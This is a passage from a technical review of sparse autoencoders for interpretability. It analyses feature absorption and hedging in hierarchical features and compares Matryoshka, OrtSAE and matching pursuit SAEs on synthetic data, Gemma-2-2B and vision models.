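When t is positive, the right-hand side describes a dictionary whose latents fire on exactly the same inputs as the true features, but whose child atom points in the wrong direction. If t = 1 and the true directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the child atom's cosine with c would be only 0.71, even though its latent would have a perfect F1.

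When t is negative, the same equation describes absorption. Latents can't be negative, so this works only if z_p + t z_c never falls below zero. The theorem avoids absorption by allowing the child to be stronger than the parent, whereas the earlier four-feature experiment gave them equal strengths. The theorem also has no L1 penalty, and its limit of K active latents equals the true number of active features, so using fewer latents doesn't lower the loss. It is unclear which assumption about strength better matches the features in a language model.

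The paper uses this to predict how SAEs of different widths represent a parent feature and its two children. If the family gets one latent, the best atom mixes the parent with both children. If it gets two, each atom combines the parent with one child, and no latent fires for the whole family. If it gets three, the parent can have its own latent. A parent that disappears as an SAE grows should therefore return when the SAE is wide enough and its L0 is suitable.

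### What a one-pass encoder cannot compute

These theorems assume the best possible sparse code for each input, which an SAE doesn't search for. In a standard ReLU SAE, the encoder computes each latent in one pass by taking an inner product, adding an offset and setting negative results to zero.

The introduction's three arrows, set 120 degrees apart, show the drawback of this. Suppose that at most two of the three features fire at once. If features 1 and 2 fire with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂. A search for the non-negative code with the smallest sum returns the correct code, (1, 1, 0). Because the three arrows cancel, any other exact non-negative code adds the same positive amount to all three strengths, so its sum is larger.

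Suppose an SAE latent must return the strength of feature 1. It has to give 1 on d₁, on d₁ + d₂ and on d₁ + d₃. Adding d₂ or d₃ must therefore leave the input's inner product with the encoder direction unchanged, so the encoder direction must be perpendicular to both. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to two directions that aren't parallel, and a latent with a zero encoder direction has the same value on every input. No encoder of this form can return the right strengths, even though the sparse codes are fully determined.

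An encoder that projects the input onto the feature directions can still detect both features when they are equally strong, since both readings are 1/2. But with strengths of 1 and 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, so the SAE misses the weaker feature. Such interference is much smaller in a space with thousands of dimensions and few active features.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that an SAE's nearly linear encoder probably can't express the usual solutions to sparse coding, which are the only ones that practical identifiability theory covers. The inference rests on a 2010 result by Gregor and LeCun, who found that predicting good sparse codes took a specialized recurrent network, even with a known dictionary and examples of the correct codes. The paper also says that researchers know little about whether SAEs learn dictionaries with unique sparse codes. Klindt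 and colleagues argue that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, but their argument doesn't automatically extend to SAEs.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the one-pass encoder in an SAE with tied weights, no offsets and no L1 penalty. It assumes that features fire independently and that each is silent with probability S. It concludes that the true directions are the best weights for certain regular arrangements of features, but that the SAE returns the right strengths in general only as S approaches 1, when almost no input has more than one active feature. Otherwise, interference shrinks some strengths and reduces others to zero. In one example, three features have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0.

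In that example, the arrows cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation as the original strengths, and no method could have recovered the original numbers. The encoder caused only the further change from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.

The result for extreme sparsity is also narrow, because it requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, which is possible for at most twice as many features as dimensions. Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE can reconstruct every input without learning any features. It needs only two latents per axis, pointing in opposite directions, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. For SAEs with that many latents, this construction appears to contradict the claim that the true directions minimize the loss when several features fire together.

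The experiments of Cui and colleagues support a weaker conclusion. With 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the inputs became sparser. But however rare the features are, a hierarchy prevents the extreme case where no input has more than one active feature, because every input with "dog" also has its parent feature.

### When the loss favors dropping the children

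Zhang and colleagues derive a penalty above which a single parent atom is cheaper than separate atoms for its children. Their generator has a parent direction v, such as "fruit", and children such as "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child has the direction

u_i = v + αr_i

where the refinements r_i have length 1 and are perpendicular to v and to one another, and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active, the activation is their sum, which contains v with strength k. The loss is the squared error plus λ for each active latent.

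The derivation compares two ways of coding this activation:

- With one atom for each child, the reconstruction is exact and k latents are active, so the cost is λk.
- With only the parent atom, one latent is active at strength k. The reconstruction misses k perpendicular refinements of length α, so the cost is α²k + λ.

The parent alone is cheaper when α²k + λ < λk, so the threshold is

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

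For example, if α = 0.5 and three children are active, λ_c = 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375:

| λ | Cost with child atoms | Cost with the parent atom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.300 | 0.900 | 1.050 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.500 | 1.500 | 1.250 |

The threshold falls towards α² as more children fire together. If only one child fires, there is no threshold, because the child's atom reconstructs the input exactly and also uses one latent.

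Zhang and colleagues call this absorption, but here the children lose their atoms. Absorption usually means that the parent's latent has gaps, which their generator couldn't produce in the usual way because the parent never fires without a child. Also, any positive L1 penalty favored the merge in the two-feature case, whereas dropping the children lowers the objective only when the penalty exceeds λ_c.

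The theorem also compares only two pure strategies. A dictionary with both the parent and the children could use whichever code had the lower loss on each input, so it would never do worse than either pure dictionary, and it would do better than the parent-only dictionary on inputs with a single child. The formula therefore doesn't show that the best dictionary contains only a parent when the SAE has room for more. Zhang and colleagues also consider mixed codes, made of the parent and some of the refinements, and show that for a given number of active children such a code never beats the better of the two pure strategies. They acknowledge that a trained SAE can still keep both kinds of atom.

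They checked the threshold in 30 synthetic settings with different family sizes and values of α². In each setting, they generated 20,000 samples and found the penalty at which using the parent gave a lower loss on half of the samples with at least two active children. The formula, applied to the most common number of active children, was off by at most 5.3%. But they trained no SAEs for this check. They computed the losses of the same two strategies that the formula compares, so the result mainly confirms the algebra and the use of one typical number of active children.

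A smaller test trained TopK SAEs, with the limit on active latents in place of λ. The SAEs switched from child atoms to a parent atom within one latent of the predicted limit in 12 of 16 settings. The four exceptions all had families of 16 children, where the SAEs kept a parent atom alongside refinements. This is moderate evidence that the tradeoff affects training in small families. The exceptions are what one would expect if a mixed dictionary is often available.

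### A guarantee for a modified training method

Most recovery theorems describe the minimum of a loss without showing that training reaches it. Chen and colleagues prove a result about training for a method that controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its offset. But the version they analyze fixes the offset at a negative value, assumes the true features have random directions, and scales down the SAE's output until each latent adjusts its direction independently of the others. If the SAE is wide enough, then with high probability each true feature has at least one latent closely aligned with it after a fixed number of steps.

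The proof requires an SAE with about n × (1/p)^s latents, where n is the number of features, p is the share of inputs on which a latent fires, and s is the number of equally strong features in each input. For 256 features, p = 0.01 and s = 3, that is 256 million latents. The experiments needed far fewer because latents interact during ordinary training, a useful effect that the proof leaves out. Once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes it, and the remaining error no longer drives other latents to learn it.

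The theorem assumes low co-occurrence between features, so it doesn't cover hierarchies. It also requires features to fire at similar rates, but a child feature is always at least as rare as its parent. In experiments with two groups of features, the simple method recovered far fewer of the rarer ones when they fired less than 30% as often as the others. A version that gives different groups of latents different target firing rates still recovered a good share of the rarer features when they fired less than 10% as often. This suggests that a single target rate would suit some levels of a hierarchy better than others, even if the co-occurrence problem were solved.

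### Training that reaches neither recovery nor merging

Plascencia tested how ordinary training handles nested features in superposition, using an experiment specified in Levine's agenda. The experiment has 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions, grouped into 128 pairs. A chosen share of the pairs are nested, meaning the second feature fires only when the first does. Independent features fire on 1 sample in 32, and active features have strengths between 1 and 2. The SAE has a ReLU encoder, an L1 penalty and no output offset.

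Plascencia ran ten of the full plan's 165 combinations of nesting, penalty and width exactly as specified, with 20 training runs each. Recovery required every feature to have its own atom, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the two. An atom counted as a merge only if it was very close to a positive combination of two features but not close to either one.

None of the 200 runs recovered the full dictionary, and none contained a merge. Instead, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly with atoms that mostly matched nothing. By a rough calculation, the average squared error was at most about 0.1% of the activations' average squared length. These are averages over 20 runs for six of the ten combinations:

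| Pairs nested | λ | Latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 | Active latents | Active true features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 123 | 8.0 |
| Half | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 2.2 | 80 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 23.1 | 115 | 6.1 |
| Half | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 0 | 122 | 6.1 |
| All | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 115 | 4.1 |
| Half | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 34.3 | 120 | 6.1 |

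For comparison, the best of 256 random atoms would have a cosine of roughly 0.35 with a given feature. The share of latents that fired was 10 to 28 times the share of true features that fired. Raising the L1 penalty from 0.003 to 0.01 made the code denser, which is possible because L1 penalizes the total size of the latents' activations, not how many fire.

Nesting can't be the main cause, because the SAEs also failed when no pairs were nested. Atoms matched the features somewhat less well when most or all pairs were nested. But a nested child fires on only 1 sample in 1,024, so nesting more pairs also makes features rarer and lowers the number active at once, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes.

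Doubling the number of updates in the best setting with 256 latents raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained on small random batches, as SAE researchers usually do, and covered all 165 combinations with another 3,300 runs. Again, no run produced a full recovery or a merge, although 1,100 of these SAEs could not have recovered all 256 features because they had only 128 latents.

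The paper's conclusion overstates its results by describing every learned atom as far from every true feature. At the 0.95 threshold, 44 of the 200 main runs matched at least one feature, for 215 matches in total. Most of these matches came from the SAEs with 512 latents, which each matched about nine features, or 3.6% of all the true features. Recovery was still very poor, but greater width clearly helped.

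The lack of merges is weaker evidence than it may appear. The definition of a merge covers only combinations of two features, so an atom that mixed three wouldn't count. The features' strengths also varied independently, so no single atom could reconstruct every input on which a parent and child both fire. Plascencia acknowledges that the result doesn't show training missed the minimum of the SAE's own loss. The proof that merging is optimal concerns two features and the best possible codes, while these SAEs had 256 features and a one-pass encoder.

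The data were difficult, with four features per dimension and about eight active at once when none were nested. But crowding alone doesn't explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues used independent features that were even more crowded, and a TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them by a looser standard, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered almost none. Whether training finds features that the data determine can therefore depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. Plascencia tested only a plain L1 SAE, without the auxiliary losses or restarting of inactive latents that many SAEs use.

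To test whether the loss or the training is at fault, one could fix the decoder at the true directions, train only the encoder, and compare the final loss with that of the SAEs above. A lower loss with the true directions would mean that training had missed a better solution, while a higher one would mean that the L1 loss with a one-pass encoder itself favors the wrong atoms. Plascencia plans related comparisons with exact sparse coding, as well as tests in which nested children fire as often as other features.

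## Training nested groups of latents to keep general features

Absorption lowers an SAE's loss, so better training on the same loss function won't remove it. Matryoshka SAEs use a different loss function, meant to keep an "animal" latent that fires on dogs even when the SAE is wide enough to also have a "dog" latent.

### A reconstruction for each prefix

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in order and choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, where m_n is the full width. The first m latents are called a prefix. Each prefix must reconstruct the activation without help from the later latents:

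â_m = b_dec + Σ_(i≤m) f_i w_i

loss = Σ_(m∈M) ‖a − â_m‖² + αL_aux

Here f_i is the value of latent i, w_i is its atom, and M is the set of sizes. The encoder runs once per input, so a latent has the same value in every prefix that contains it. The earliest latents affect every term of the sum, while the last ones affect only the term for the full SAE. Versions with an L1 penalty add a penalty term for each prefix.

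The earlier two-feature case, where "animal" has direction p and the activation for a dog is p + c, shows why this opposes absorption. Suppose a small prefix contains the "animal" latent but not the "dog" latent. If the "animal" latent fires on dogs, the prefix reconstructs p but not c, and its squared error is 1. If the latent doesn't fire on dogs, the prefix reconstructs neither direction, and its squared error is 2. The full SAE can reconstruct the dog exactly in either case, so absorption adds 1 to the total loss.

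The gap still reduces the L1 penalty. On each dog, absorption reduces the full SAE's penalty by (2 − √2)λ and the prefix's penalty by λ, about 1.59λ in total. The gap therefore lowers the loss only if λ is above about 0.63, whereas without the prefix any positive λ was enough. The earlier four-feature experiment used a λ of 0.00003, far below this threshold.

This protection exists only if some prefix ends between the parent's latent and the child's. Nabeshima's version, which the group used in its toy experiment, draws the prefix sizes at random for each batch and favors short prefixes. A boundary can then fall between any two latents, though it rarely falls between two that are close together. The other version, which Bussmann and colleagues used for their main experiments, fixes the sizes before training, so it doesn't protect a parent and child in the same group. On Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs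 of about 16,000 latents, random sizes did about as well as fixed ones, except on probing, where they did slightly worse.

The parent's latent must also come before the child's, which isn't guaranteed. Suppose that "animal" (direction p) fires on 30% of inputs with strength 1, and "dog" (direction c) fires on a third of those with strength 3. A single latent that learns p lowers the average squared error by 0.3, while one that learns p + 3c lowers it by at least 0.1 × (1² + 3²) = 1.0. The first latent would then represent dogs and include the "animal" direction. A later "animal" latent could fail to fire on dogs without increasing the error, because every prefix containing it would also contain the "dog" latent. We don't know how often language models have child features so much stronger than their parents.

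### From a tree of features to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on an extension of Chanin and colleagues' absorption model. They arranged 20 features of a 20-dimensional space in a tree and let each child fire only when its parent did, with about 1.23 features active per sample on average. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. The Matryoshka SAE used ten prefixes per batch, always including the full width.

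The standard SAE showed absorption, but in the Matryoshka SAE the parents' latents kept firing when child features were present. Each atom closely matched one true feature, apart from small components of others. This is good evidence that the nested loss removes the gaps in the parents' firing. But the experiment had enough latents and dimensions for every feature, so it didn't test the method under superposition or with too few latents.

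A four-layer language model trained on simple children's stories gave a similar result. An SAE with 300 latents had one that activated on female words, including "she", "girl" and women's names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents also had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent for female words still activated on both names.

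The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had 65,536 latents, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and trained on 500 million tokens. The comparison below is with BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 40, using first letters as the parent features:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
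| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The loss of two percentage points in explained variance is small, and we would expect some loss, since absorption lets an SAE reconstruct more with fewer active latents. At higher L0, replacing Gemma's activations with the reconstructions harmed its predictions about equally for both kinds of SAE. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer.

Matryoshka SAEs also beat BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 on 35 sparse probing tasks, which covered professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared more than 200 SAEs of seven types and likewise found that Matryoshka SAEs were much better at separating concepts. Their advantage grew with width, whereas standard SAEs often get worse on such tests as they get wider.

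Matryoshka SAEs showed no such advantage on a model trained to play chess, where researchers can check latents against the actual position on the board. At an L0 of up to 150, they captured the state of the board about as well as four other types of SAE, and at higher L0 they did slightly worse. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this model has only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 takes up much of its capacity. Chess positions may also be less hierarchical than language. Even so, the result suggests that the nested loss helps with particular kinds of dependence rather than with recovery in general.

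*Attribution-Guided Distillation* raises a separate limitation: nesting keeps early latents general but doesn't ensure that different training runs find the same ones.

 This 2025 paper makes the same point about SAEs trained at different values of L0.

### A narrow prefix is a narrow SAE

A small prefix is in effect a narrow SAE, and a narrow SAE hedges, meaning that its "animal" latent takes in part of "dog" to lower the squared error. The argument for nesting, however, depends on a small prefix learning a clean "animal" latent. Chanin and colleagues therefore argue that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. The smallest prefix in the main Gemma experiment has 2,048 latents, within the range of widths where they had measured the most hedging.

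A rough calculation shows how the two parts of the loss compete. Suppose that a share q of animals are dogs, the prefix has only an "animal" latent with atom p + xc, and the prefix's loss has weight β. If we hold the latent's strength constant and ignore the sparsity penalty, the expected loss on an animal is

β[q(1 − x)² + (1 − q)x²] + (1 − q)x²

The part in brackets is the prefix's error. The last term is the full SAE's error, which comes only from animals that aren't dogs, because on a dog the "dog" latent can supply the missing 1 − x. The loss is lowest at

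x = βq / (β + 1 − q)

If 20% of animals are dogs, a separate narrow SAE would have x = 0.20, while a standard Matryoshka SAE, with β = 1, would have x = 0.11. The full SAE's loss therefore reduces the mixing by almost half but doesn't remove it. The remaining mixing may explain the small unwanted components in the tree experiment.

Chanin and colleagues showed the effect with four latents and four perpendicular features, a parent and three children. The parent fired on 25% of samples, and each child fired on 15% of those. The only inner prefix contained one latent. They started training at the correct solution, so any movement away from it came from the loss. When only the prefix's own loss trained the first latent, which corresponds to an infinite β, its encoder gained a positive component of every child. With no prefix loss, the encoder gained negative components instead, as absorption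 predicts.

A mixed parent atom could still detect the parent feature well, so it isn't obviously a mistake. Suppose that 40% of animals are dogs, 40% are birds and 20% are neither. The activations then form three clusters, and a latent meaning "any of these three" might reasonably point towards their center, p + 0.4c_dog + 0.4c_bird. However, the activations for animals that are neither dogs nor birds contain p without the other two directions, so the data distinguish p from the mixture. Using the mixed atom to add "animal" to an activation would also add some "dog" and some "bird".

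### Changing the weights of the prefixes

Hedging adds the child to the parent's encoder and absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two cancel. Their "balance" Matryoshka SAE multiplies the loss of each prefix by its own weight, β_m. In the four-feature model, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave a nearly perfect SAE.

The cancellation can't be complete in general, because absorption leaves the parent's atom unchanged and so can't cancel hedging there. A lower weight does shrink that hedging. With q = 0.15, the formula above gives x = 0.08 at β = 1 and x = 0.03 at β = 0.25. One weight also can't suit every child. When the researchers changed the three children's rates to 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's firings, the best weight was about 0.17, and the parent's latent still slightly hedged the most common child and slightly absorbed into the rarest. They suggest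 learning a separate weight for each latent, but haven't tested this.

For language models, they trained BatchTopK versions on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40 and prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents. The full SAE had weight 1, and each smaller prefix's weight was a fixed fraction of the next larger one's. They trained ten SAEs for each fraction. SAEs with a fraction of about 0.75, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, did better than both a standard SAE and an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting, and a test of whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, and their absorption stayed low.

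One test gave a different result from the others. Removing a misleading cue from a classifier worked better with larger weights on the inner prefixes, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Chanin later found that a perfect SAE scores below many trained ones on this test, which is a reason to rely less on its result.

Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and preferred equal ones. They weighted each prefix by the number of latents it added, for example 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 for prefixes of a quarter, a half and all of the latents. Gemma's predictions from the reconstructions became about as good as with a BatchTopK SAE, but absorption got worse. They also tried the opposite change, preventing the losses of larger prefixes from affecting earlier latents. This reduced absorption at low L0 but made probing worse, as we would expect if it increased hedging. Together, these results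 favor a moderate reduction in the inner weights, though the best amount probably depends on the prefix sizes and how often the children fire.

### Penalizing overlap between atoms

The loss can also discourage absorption without any ordering of the latents. The merged atom (p + c)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the "animal" atom, while the correct atoms have a cosine of 0. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore add a penalty on overlap between atoms to a BatchTopK SAE:

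L_orth = average over i of (max_(j≠i) cos(w_i, w_j))²

For each atom, the penalty is the square of its cosine similarity to the most similar other atom. In the two-feature case, this gives 0 for the true dictionary and 0.5 for the merged one. Comparing all pairs would be too slow for a wide SAE, so the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 at each step and compares atoms only within a group. The main experiments used a penalty weight of 0.25.

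On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, the paper reports that OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65%, or 0.17, compared with BatchTopK. Those two figures imply a remaining rate of about 0.09, but an appendix gives rates of 0.15 to 0.20 for the same layer and L0, so the exact improvement is uncertain. The results for layer 20 of two models, also at an L0 of 70, are clearer:

| Model and SAE | Explained variance | Average cosine with nearest atom | Absorption rate |
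|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.015 |
| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.070 |

OrtSAE cut absorption by more than half in both models and lost less than one percentage point of explained variance. Matryoshka SAEs lost three to five points but had far less absorption than OrtSAE, even though their atoms overlapped more, so low overlap doesn't by itself mean low absorption. The nested loss directly penalizes a parent latent that fails to fire, whereas the overlap penalty depends only on the decoder.

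OrtSAE also takes somewhat less time to train than a Matryoshka SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues computed the penalty on every fifth step, training took 4% to 11% longer than for BatchTopK, depending on the size of the groups. Their Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer than BatchTopK, much less than the 50% that Bussmann and colleagues reported.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that OrtSAE avoids the hedging of Matryoshka SAEs because it has no narrow inner groups. That is reasonable, but OrtSAE's penalty on similar atoms doesn't prevent hedging caused by missing latents. If "dog" has no latent, an "animal" atom that contains some of "dog" needn't be similar to any other atom. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't test OrtSAE on synthetic data, so we don't know whether its less similar atoms are closer to the true features.

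### When the true features overlap

Penalizing overlap between atoms conflicts only slightly with superposition when features are unrelated, even though superposition requires directions to overlap. With 65,536 atoms in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between pairs is at least about 0.02, and random directions already come close to that minimum. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) penalizes the sum of squared inner products over all pairs, rather than each atom's similarity to its nearest neighbor. Both penalties mainly affect atoms that are much more similar than random directions.

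Related features are a harder case. In a strict hierarchy, as shown earlier, the activations may not determine how much of the parent's direction belongs to the child. A penalty on overlap then selects the child direction that is perpendicular to the parent's. This fits the finding by Park and colleagues that a child's refinement is perpendicular to its parent, although they measured this after whitening. If two correlated features also fire alone, the data do determine their directions, and if those directions overlap, the penalty pushes the atoms away from them.

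Some features may also need many similar atoms. For example, if a model represented the time of day as a position on a circle, twelve latents spaced evenly around it would each have a cosine of 0.87 with their neighbors. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for signs of this. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, atoms were much closer to their nearest neighbors than random ones would be, but few were nearly identical, though some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 with another latent. In SAEs for Inception-v1, an image network, a meaningful share of latents had very similar neighbors. Such overlap could come from absorption, duplicated latents or the model's own geometry, and the penalty applies to all three in the same way.

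OrtSAE loses little explained variance, but this is only weak evidence that its penalty preserves such features, since a wrong dictionary can also reconstruct well. *C²R* (2026) argues that the penalty can destroy rare features because it treats all atoms equally, however strongly their latents fire. Its alternative scales the penalty on similar atoms by the size of their activations, and it reports further gains from combining the two methods.

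The penalty can also apply only where overlap is least expected. Muchane and colleagues use one on the top-level latents of a hierarchical SAE but not on the more specific latents below them. Their penalty pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the atoms of the other top-level latents, so that one latent's output doesn't activate another. The more specific latents can then keep directions close to one another, but the SAE needs an explicit division between general and specific latents.

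## Choosing latents one at a time, and building a tree into the dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs and OrtSAE change the loss but keep the usual encoder, which computes every latent from the same input in a single pass. The value of a "dog" latent therefore can't depend on how much of the activation the "animal" latent has already explained. A different kind of encoder chooses latents one at a time and fits each one to the part of the activation that the earlier ones left unexplained. Other designs build a tree into the dictionary, so that each specific latent belongs to a more general one.

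### The matching pursuit encoder

Mallat and Zhang introduced matching pursuit in 1993 as a way to find sparse codes for a known dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used it as the encoder of an SAE. The encoder keeps a residual, r, which starts as the activation minus the offset b_dec. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take the inner product of r with every atom, and pick the atom with the largest one.
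2. Add that inner product to the value of the atom's latent.
3. Multiply the atom by the same number and subtract the result from r.

After T rounds, at most T latents are active. The encoder uses the same atoms as the decoder, so it needs no weights of its own.

Take the activation 2p + c, where p and c are again the perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog". If the atoms are p and c, their inner products with the activation are 2 and 1. The encoder picks p with a value of 2, which leaves c, and then picks c with a value of 1. The "animal" latent fires on a dog, as it should.

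Repeated steps can also find features that a single pass misses. In the earlier example of three arrows at 120 degrees, features 1 and 2 had strengths of 1 and 0.4, and a single projection missed feature 2. Matching pursuit first picks feature 1 with a value of 0.8, which leaves a residual of 0.2d₁ + 0.4d₂. The projection of this residual onto d₂ is 0.3, so the encoder picks feature 2 next. A third step raises feature 1 to 0.95, and further steps bring the two values closer to 1 and 0.4.

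### A merged atom can still come first

Now add the merged atom m = (p + c)/√2 to the dictionary. Its inner product with 2p + c is 3/√2, or about 2.12, which is larger than the 2 for p, so the encoder picks the merged atom first:

| Step | Atoms p and c | Atoms p, c and m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks p at 2.00, leaving c | Picks m at 2.12, leaving 0.5p − 0.5c |
| 2 | Picks c at 1.00, leaving 0 | Picks p at 0.50, leaving −0.5c |

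In the right-hand column, the encoder can't remove the remaining −0.5c, because no atom has a positive inner product with it. The "animal" latent is 0.5 instead of 2, which is partial absorption, even though both correct atoms were available. The encoder picks the merged atom first whenever the weaker feature is more than about 41% as strong as the other. Matching pursuit alone therefore doesn't rule out merged atoms.

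Training might still remove the merged atom. After two steps on 2p + c, a dictionary with only p and m leaves a squared error of 0.25, while one with p and c leaves none, so varying strengths favor the true dictionary. But if both features always have strength 1 and the limit is one step, only the merged dictionary reconstructs a dog exactly. This resembles the earlier BatchTopK experiment, where the limit on active latents was also too low for the true features.

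The procedure's main guarantee is that each new residual is perpendicular to the atom just picked, but the residual may not stay perpendicular to earlier atoms. In the example, the residual after step 2 is perpendicular to p but no longer to m. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a variant, refits all the chosen latents after every step. With p and m it would find p + √2m, which equals 2p + c exactly. Refitting would therefore remove the error, but that error is what makes training favor the true dictionary.

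### Perpendicular levels

The group behind the matching pursuit SAE designed it for a particular geometry, which they call conditional orthogonality. Suppose that each feature i has a level ℓ(i) in a hierarchy. A dictionary with atoms w_i is conditionally orthogonal if

w_i · w_j = 0 whenever ℓ(i) ≠ ℓ(j)

Features on the same level may overlap. "Animal" can overlap with "plant", and "dog" with "bird", but "animal" must be perpendicular to "dog".

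*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents conditional orthogonality as a paraphrase of Park and colleagues' finding, but it is a stronger condition. Park and colleagues found that a parent is perpendicular to the refinement that leads to its own child. Conditional orthogonality also requires "animal" to be perpendicular to the refinement for "oak", which belongs to a different parent. Each level therefore needs its own dimensions, and superposition can occur only within a level.

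The group argues that matching pursuit promotes this geometry because each atom has to explain something the previous one didn't. That is plausible as a tendency, but the next atom doesn't have to be perpendicular to the last one just because the residual is. In the example above, the encoder picked m and then p, which are 45 degrees apart.

Their measurements do show less overlap among the atoms picked for one input. They measured overlap with the Babel function, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and any r others. On several vision models, the full dictionaries of matching pursuit SAEs had higher scores than those of other SAEs, but the atoms active together on an input had lower scores. The encoder can therefore use a dictionary containing similar atoms without activating them together. This is good evidence of low redundancy in each code, but it doesn't show whether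 the atoms match true features.

### Known features, images and text

The test against known features used 20 features in a two-level tree, adapted from the one that Bussmann and colleagues used for Matryoshka SAEs. Eleven features were at the top, and three of those had three children each. The researchers compared four kinds of SAE at fixed L0 targets. They measured how far the inner products between learned atoms differed from the true ones, separately within and across levels, and took the median of ten runs. When features on the same level overlapped only slightly, the results were:

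| SAE | Across levels | Within a level |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and BatchTopK | Child atoms absorbed the parent | True overlap kept |
| Matryoshka | Levels stayed separate | Siblings pointed partly away from each other |
| Matching pursuit | Levels stayed separate | True overlap kept |

The matching pursuit SAE preserved both the separation between levels and the structure within them up to a moderate overlap within levels. With more overlap, both got worse, and eventually it kept the levels apart by sacrificing structure within them.

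Hedging could explain the Matryoshka result. Suppose the "animal" atom includes 0.1 of each of its three children's directions. To reconstruct a dog, the "dog" latent must then add 0.9 of the dog direction and subtract 0.1 of each sibling's. The atoms of two siblings then have a cosine of about −0.2, although the true directions are perpendicular.

This experiment is evidence that sequential encoding can recover a small hierarchy. But the data were built to satisfy conditional orthogonality, so the test suited the method. The scores also compare only directions, not when the latents fire.

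On images, the main advantage of matching pursuit SAEs was better reconstruction. For four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, they explained more variance than the other types at the same L0. Running a trained matching pursuit SAE for more steps also doesn't increase the error, whereas a TopK SAE can get worse when k differs from its training value. On CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents for either images or captions, while the matching pursuit SAE learned many that responded to both.

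In a companion paper, *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) looked for a hierarchy in images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with 1,000 atoms and ten active latents. In the matching pursuit SAE, the atoms with the largest average values looked like whole digits. The encoder tended to pick these atoms early, and later steps added pen strokes.

Costa and colleagues interpret this order as a sign of hierarchical structure. The order does go from coarse to fine, but a whole "3" isn't the parent of a stroke that also occurs in "8". An atom that resembles the whole image also has a large inner product with it, just as the merged atom did with 2p + c. Ayonrinde and colleagues found that SAEs with the shortest descriptions learned strokes, while sparser ones learned whole digits. The digit atoms could therefore be combinations of features rather than general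 features.

The results on text are worse. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Of the types they compared, matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction, but it did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and feature splitting, and its latents were harder to describe. Merged atoms would produce this combination of results. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer another explanation based on SynthSAEBench, which is that the greedy steps fit noise from superposition. The method's results on the small synthetic tree therefore did not predict its performance on a language model well.

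### Trees in sparse coding

A matching pursuit SAE still has a flat list of latents, and nothing in it records that "dog" belongs to "animal". Explicit trees also come from older work on sparse coding. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues arranged the atoms of a dictionary in a tree. They gave each atom a group containing itself and all its descendants, and used the penalty

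Ω(f) = Σ_g v_g ‖f_g‖

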